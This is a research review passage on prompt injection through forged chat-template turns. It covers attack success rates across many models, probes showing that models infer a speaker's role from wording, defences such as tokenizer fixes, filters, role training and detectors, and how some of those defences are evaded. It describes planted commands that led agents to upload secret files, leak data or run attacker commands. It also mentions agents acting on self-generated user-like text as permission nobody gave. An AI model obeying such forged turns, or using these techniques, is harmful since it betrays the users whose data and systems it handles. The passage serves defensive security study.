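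The attack worked better when the foreign template resembled the model's own. Chang and colleagues measured resemblance by feeding templates to smaller models from three of the families and comparing the resulting internal vectors. By this measure, Qwen-3's and Kimi-K2's templates were very similar. On InjecAgent, Kimi-K2 followed 53.7% of instructions in Qwen-3's template, against 15.6% in plain text. When the researchers rewrote the markers in look-alike Unicode characters, which a person would read as the same text, the success rate fell to about the level of plain-text instructions.

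Foreign templates also worked on closed models, whose developers keep their formats private. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o followed 6.4% of plain-text instructions and 40.1% of those in the template of GPT-OSS, its open-weight relative. A related model's template was not always the most effective. On InjecAgent, Grok-3 followed 19.7% of instructions in Grok-2's template but 50.9% of those in the template of Google's Gemma-3. Gemini-2.5-Pro was more resistant on AgentDojo, where five of the seven templates succeeded less often than plain text.

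Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models have templates similar to those of open models. That is plausible for GPT-4o, since OpenAI devised the ChatML format that Qwen uses. But a closed model might also respond to any text that looks enough like a chat boundary, even if its own template is different. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Tests on the frontier models of 2026 are discussed with the defences below.

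Forged turns have also worked on commercial products. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 942 commercial agents and found 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. These ranged from leaking private data to running an attacker's commands. In a separate case, text planted in the comments on a public web page gave the attacker full control of a user's cloud desktop.

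### Warnings, delimiters and detectors

Chang and colleagues tried five defences on Qwen-3 and Grok-3. Three only change the prompt. The first warns the model not to obey instructions in tool output, including any formatted as chat roles. The second puts delimiters around tool output and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The third repeats the user's request after the tool output. Even with these defences, forged turns succeeded more often than plain instructions did against the same models without any defence. This comparison does not show how much each defence reduced the success of forged turns.

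The other two defences, Protect AI's open classifier and the commercial product Lakera Guard, are detectors that screen tool output before the model reads it. Both lowered the success rate of every version of the attack. The plain dialogue got past them most often, and putting it in forged markers made it less successful, so the detectors probably react mainly to the markers.

Detectors interfere with users' tasks because a single alarm removes the whole tool result, including whatever the user needed from it. Deng and colleagues tested a similar classifier in AgentDojo's office workspace. Under a ChatInject attack, GPT-4.1 completed 91.6% of users' tasks without the detector and 29.2% with it.

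Filters that simply delete template markers also proved insufficient, since imperfect copies of the markers still worked better than plain text.

### How a model decides who is speaking

Imperfect copies may work because, as Edelman and colleagues suggest, training does little to make a model rely on the real marker alone. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for direct evidence inside the models. They argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

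They built role probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vector for a token and estimate which role the model assigns to it. Real conversations would make poor training data for a probe. User messages sit between user markers and also read like requests, so a probe might learn to recognise either feature. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the markers of each role in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could learn only the trace that the markers leave on the words between them. For a token t with internal vector h, the score for the user role is

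$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

The probes then identified the roles in real conversations, although they had not been trained on any, and still did so after the researchers removed every marker. In one chat about gardening, the user's words averaged 74% Userness with the correct markers and 75% with none. Text that sounds like a user apparently has much the same effect inside the model as a user marker does.

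Ye and colleagues next simulated an agent reading a planted message by wrapping 200 real conversations in tool markers. The Userness of the users' words stayed between 76% and 88% in all four open-weight models, when it should have dropped to nearly zero if the models relied on the markers. The probability assigned to the tool role stayed below 20%. In GPT-OSS-20B, Userness fell only from 99.7% to 87.6%.

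To test whether this affects what an agent does, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They framed the same command in 212 ways. Some framings stated that it came from the user, some named another role, and some imitated other models' chat headers. The researchers measured the Userness of the command itself, excluding the framing, in 1,000 runs and grouped the runs by that measure. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness, and the rate rose almost steadily to 70% in the group with the highest.

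Framings that named the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Even among the framings that named the user, higher Userness was associated with higher attack success, so the probe measures something beyond the stated role.

Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. On the project's web page, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude's answer includes something that sounds like a user's command, and Claude later acts on it as though the user had given it. This way, an agent could appear to receive permission that nobody gave.

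The theory explains why a forged turn need not be exact, but it fits GLM-4.5 poorly. Under the theory, a request should sound equally like a user in any template, yet on InjecAgent GLM-4.5 obeyed 57.2% of instructions in its own template and at most 0.3% in any other. The exact markers evidently matter a great deal for this model, which Ye and colleagues did not probe. An experiment by Zhan, Song and colleagues, covered with the defences, tests the reserved tokens separately from their spelling.

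### Is role confusion the cause?

A high Userness score predicts that an attack will work, but the perceived role might not be what makes the model obey. Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, investigated this in a post on the forum LessWrong. Mogford repeated part of the study on GPT-OSS-20B, using jailbreaks that imitate the model's reasoning, and got results in the same direction. Mogford then changed the model's internal state while leaving the text alone, using 16 harmful requests.

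Pushing the internal state along the direction that the probe had found barely changed how often the attacks worked. The method was evidently too weak to test the theory, because when Mogford tried a direction built specifically to change compliance, it had hardly any effect either. A stronger method, which replaced the model's internal representation of the whole planted passage, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. But random changes of the same size did equally well, so the drop can't be attributed to roles in particular.

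One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the probe measures role perception but does not cause it, so steering along the probe's direction need not change behaviour. The author bases the causal claim on the agent experiment. The command was identical in every run and only the framing varied, so anything that raised both Userness and obedience would have to be role perception or part of it.

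This rules out the explanation that some commands were inherently more likely to be obeyed than others. But claiming that the user wrote a command could still both raise its Userness and separately give the model a reason to obey it, just as a person might act on a forwarded request without mistaking who forwarded it. Testing this would require changing the role a model perceives without changing the words it reads, which neither of Mogford's methods could do.

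## Defences: tokenizers, filters, training and detection

A forged turn can contain up to three cues: a reserved token, text that looks like a marker, and wording that sounds like a user. Changing the tokenizer removes the reserved token, and filters can remove some of the text that looks like a marker. Training and detection are the available defences against wording that merely sounds like a user.

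### StruQ's reserved delimiters

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes its defence as the first designed with forged turns in mind. It protects programs that send a model an instruction together with untrusted data, such as a CV to assess. The program submits the two separately, and StruQ joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens. It also deletes the text of those delimiters from the data, repeating this until none remains, because removing one delimiter could join the two halves of another.

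The model then has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instruction examples. They left half of the examples unchanged and, in the other half, added a second instruction to every example that came with data. In some cases, they put a fake answer and imitation delimiters before the added instruction. The correct response always ignored the added instruction.

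Forged turns with the real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models and never against StruQ. Near-miss spellings, which the filter mostly lets through, succeeded at most 1% of the time. By comparison, a warning in the prompt only reduced the success rate on Llama to 83%. StruQ barely changed the quality of the models' answers. However, GCG, which optimises a string of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time against StruQ on Llama, down from 97%.

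StruQ's reserved tokens may have contributed less than its training. When Chen and colleagues kept the filter and the training but wrote the delimiters in ordinary text, the strongest forged-delimiter attack succeeded only 1% of the time. StruQ doesn't suit open-ended chat, where users would have to mark which parts of their own messages are instructions.

### An option that misses the tool markers

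Operators can change how a model's tokenizer treats messages without retraining the model. The usual advice is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers that encodes typed markers as ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues audited 256 chat tokenizers and found all of them forgeable by default. With the option on, an attacker could still forge at least one marker on 56.6% of them.

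The option covers only tokens that the model's files declare as special, and many developers don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. With the option on, 84.7% of the Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% of the DeepSeek ones remained forgeable, but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI did.

Zhan and colleagues found the same omission in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which together serve 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models. Agents are especially exposed because untrusted text reaches them through tool results. Forged blocks made only of the uncovered markers succeeded 9 to 20 percentage points more often when the markers were encoded as reserved tokens than when they were encoded as ordinary ones.

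### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose a more thorough fix. A tokenizer normally looks for markers in a table of added tokens before it splits the remaining text into word pieces. Nameless tokenization separates these two jobs:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the table in the copy. The reserved tokens keep their numbers and vectors, but no text leads to them any more, which is why Yang and colleagues call them nameless.
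2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders instead of messages, so that every marker in the result must come from the template.
3. Replace those markers directly with their token numbers.
4. Put the messages back and encode all the remaining text with the copied tokenizer.

If C is the set of reserved tokens that the template uses and E(t) is the set of tokens that the copied tokenizer produces from a text t, then

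$$E(t) \cap C = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t$$

A filter needs a list of forbidden strings, so an attacker can look for a variant that isn't on it. Nameless tokenization needs no list because the copied tokenizer cannot produce a reserved token from any string. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered markers, varying the capitalization, spacing and Unicode form. Normal tokenization turned 27.3% of them into input containing a reserved token, compared with 5.1% with the option on and none with nameless tokenization.

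Filters that deleted, masked or rewrote the markers also blocked all of these variants, but they changed the message, which matters when, for example, a programmer asks a model to debug a chat log. On 200 questions about text containing markers, models scored 2.2% after deletion, 24.1% with the best filter and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. The test texts were synthetic, so the results don't show how often real users would notice the damage.

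### Same characters, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker cannot use reserved tokens. They placed forged turns in InjecAgent's tool results. For each case, they prepared versions with the same characters, encoding the forged markers as reserved tokens in one version and as ordinary tokens in another.

Spelling out the markers makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, which could itself affect the model. A control version therefore kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the lengths matched. The researchers defined the value of the reserved tokens as

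$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{reserved, matched length}) - \text{ASR}(\text{ordinary})$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The table gives the results in percent for 400 cases in which the attacker's instruction harms the user directly. The last column shows the same injection with plain role labels instead of markers.

| Model | Reserved, matched length | Ordinary | Gap in points | Plain labels |
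|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58 | 51.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60 | 0.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 26.2 | 59 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8 | 20.4 |

The added length made almost no difference. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, forged markers in ordinary tokens did worse than plain labels. GLM-4.5 had a large gap because it relies heavily on its own reserved tokens. This also helps explain why it followed almost no instructions in other models' templates in the ChatInject tests.

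Qwen3-8B mostly responded to the text of the markers, and its reasoning seems to have helped it do so. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the gap grew to 50 points. Deng and colleagues had earlier found no effect from splitting markers on this model. Zhan and colleagues point out that the earlier study measured a probability already close to 100%, which left no room for a difference.

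Chat training appears to give the reserved tokens their influence. In all three pairs of base and chat models that Zhan and colleagues compared, the chat model favoured the reserved markers more strongly than the base model did. But the influence is not tied to a particular token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time when the researchers replaced each forged marker's vector with that of a different reserved token.

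A tokenizer can offer only limited protection, because an attacker who searched for other ways to write the markers regained most of the lost success, often using the same principle as MetaBreak's stand-in tokens. On complete AgentDojo tasks, the gap was 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 points for the larger Qwen3-32B. On InjecAgent, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 18 points.

### Why the fix sometimes seems to do little

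Nameless tokenization also gives untrusted text only ordinary tokens, but in Yang and colleagues' main test it lowered the success rate of a forged user turn only from 99.9% to 92.8%. Little in the test would lead a model to refuse, since the planted instruction asked for a harmless string and the system message merely stated the task. The instruction also often worked without any markers.

The reserved tokens mattered more when the system message told the models to treat the user's text as data. With that warning, Ministral-3-8B ignored every plain injection but followed 99.0% of forged user turns, and nameless tokenization cut that to 23.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, nameless tokenization roughly halved the success rate. These conditions resemble those of Zhan and colleagues, whose attacks arrived in tool results, which a model has less reason to obey. Yang and colleagues could test forged tool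 results on only two models, where nameless tokenization cut the success rate from 33.1% to 7.4% even without the warning.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. With the warning in place, GPT-OSS-20B still followed nearly all forged turns, whichever tokens they used. Qwen-3.8-27B followed 45.9% of forged turns with reserved tokens and 41.2% of those without, a small gap, consistent with the one on Qwen3-8B.

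In one case, encoding the markers as ordinary text instead of reserved tokens raised the average success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%. Three of the five models accounted for the increase, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 25.7% to 90.9%. A likely reason is that the reserved tokens moved the instruction out of the user's message and opened a new, empty user turn after it, while ordinary text left the instruction in the message the model was about to answer. Deleting the markers also raised the average, to 64.5%.

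### Filtering text that looks like a marker

Removing exact markers doesn't stop imitations. The misspelled markers that Yang and colleagues tested worked equally well with or without each filter, because none of the filters detected them.

Some applications alter marker-like text by accident. Handlebars, a common program for filling in templates, rewrites angle brackets by default to protect web pages from injected code. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether this also protects prompts and found that it broke up every marker built from angle brackets, including ChatML's, but left Markdown headings and speaker names followed by a colon intact.

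GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern. The rewriting cut the success rate of attacks with Llama-3's markers from 56% to 12%, but attacks with speaker names succeeded every time, with or without it. Overall, the success rate fell from 68% to 54%. The choice of model mattered far more than the rewriting. GPT-4.1 mini followed about 95% of the planted instructions either way, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed practically none.

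### Training models to rank roles

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the instruction hierarchy formally as a rule for conflicting instructions. Going down the ranks from the system message, let C_i be the responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, and B_i the responses that remain acceptable after that role. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

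A model thus follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it.

Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on simple instruction conflicts that a short program could grade, while a second model wrote attacks against it. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the success rate of paid testers, who could refine their attacks, fell from 36.2% to 11.7% of tasks. The model also became more resistant to forged system messages, which Guo and colleagues had held out of training. This kind of training can therefore make a model somewhat less likely to accept a claimed role, even though the rule itself assumes that roles are genuine. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

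### Frontier models still follow forged users

Edelman and colleagues tested six frontier models on more than a hundred random pairs of office tasks from AgentDojo. They compared how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user requested it and when the request came from a forged user turn in a tool result.

| Model | Real user | Forged user | Forged as share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
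| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The forged markers reached the models as ordinary tokens, so the tokenizer fix was already in place. Opus 5's figure above 100% is within the margin of error.

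Edelman and colleagues inserted the injected text into the tool result unchanged, which gave the attacker an advantage. AgentDojo normally puts tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes some characters. With YAML, forged turns still worked 87% as often as real requests on GPT-5.4, but the attack failed on Opus 5. With tool results in JSON and the special characters escaped, the figures were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. The permissive set-up therefore exaggerates the problem somewhat, but the weakness exists without it.

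### Why training against one cue leaves the other

Edelman and colleagues investigated why the training that models had already received against prompt injection might not stop forged turns. They trained a tiny two-layer model on artificial conversations in which users and tools drew on different distributions of words. After ordinary chat training, the model inferred roles from content, so it mistook tool messages containing user-like words for user messages. Further training on such messages corrected this, but the model then began to treat imitation markers as real ones, which it had not done before.

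A model that Edelman and colleagues constructed by hand shows how this can happen. To identify the last speaker, it gives each earlier position j a score and reads the role word at the position with the highest:

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

Here n is 1 at a word naming the user or tool role, and the two s terms indicate whether a real or an imitation start marker comes just before it. The term κj favours recent positions, and β sets the weight of the structural cues. With η = 0 imitation markers have no effect, and with η = 1 they count as much as real ones. If the training data contains no imitation markers, the last term is always zero on that data, so every value of η gives the same answers and training does not favour the safe value, η = 0.

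Edelman and colleagues found the same thing in a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. When they asked it who had sent particular passages, both misleading content and fake markers fooled it every time. After fine-tuning against misleading content, it scored perfectly on new attacks of that kind but still failed every test with imitations of Qwen's own markers. Fine-tuning against fake markers had the opposite result. Developers would need to train against both, and even then a model might learn to resist only the attacks it had seen.

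### Giving every token a role

Another approach builds each token's role into the model's input, so the model doesn't have to infer the role from markers. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token a different vector depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. An earlier method, instructional segment embedding, adds a role vector to each token's usual vector.

When Yang and colleagues tested released models, forged user turns succeeded 61.1% of the time on the ordinary model, 26.0% with segment embeddings and never with ASIDE. But the ASIDE model was 74.7% accurate on normal tasks, compared with 86.1% for the ordinary model. Both methods also require retraining, whereas an operator can change a tokenizer without modifying the model.

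### Detecting a mistaken role

The software that runs a model always has a record of where each message came from. Edelman and colleagues detect forged turns by comparing the true role with the one the model assigns. Asking the model who sent a passage worked until the attacker added an instruction to lie about it. Gemma 4 31B then reported none of the forged passages, and Qwen3.5-27B reported a quarter.

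A linear probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Like Ye and colleagues' role probes, it estimates a role for each token, but Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations filled with random tokens. The tokens' meaning and style gave no clue to their roles, so the probe had to learn how the model represents the roles set by real markers. It raises an alarm if it assigns any token in a tool result to a different role. Because it uses the highest token score instead of the average, an attacker can't hide a forged turn in a long harmless text.

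On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the successful attacks in the test set with no false alarms, and did better than probes trained on actual injections. But they detect only cases where the model misidentifies a text's role, so they miss instructions that the model follows even though it correctly identifies them as tool output. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, so it is unclear how well the probes would detect text optimised to evade them.

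### Results from the laboratories

Anthropic uses probes in many of its products to screen tool results for injected instructions. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios without the probes and in 4 with them. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded when a second safeguard also checked the model's actions.

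On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5 without these safeguards, and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own August tests, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol and about 3% against its two sister models.

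Opus 5's 2.0% on the benchmark may be consistent with its willingness to follow forged users almost as readily as real ones, because the two tests differed. The benchmark's attacks aimed at irreversible harm, which a model may refuse no matter who asks. Edelman and colleagues corrected for such refusals and used forged turns throughout. Anthropic's prompt-injection results include no separate figure for forged role markers, so they don't show how well its probes catch them.
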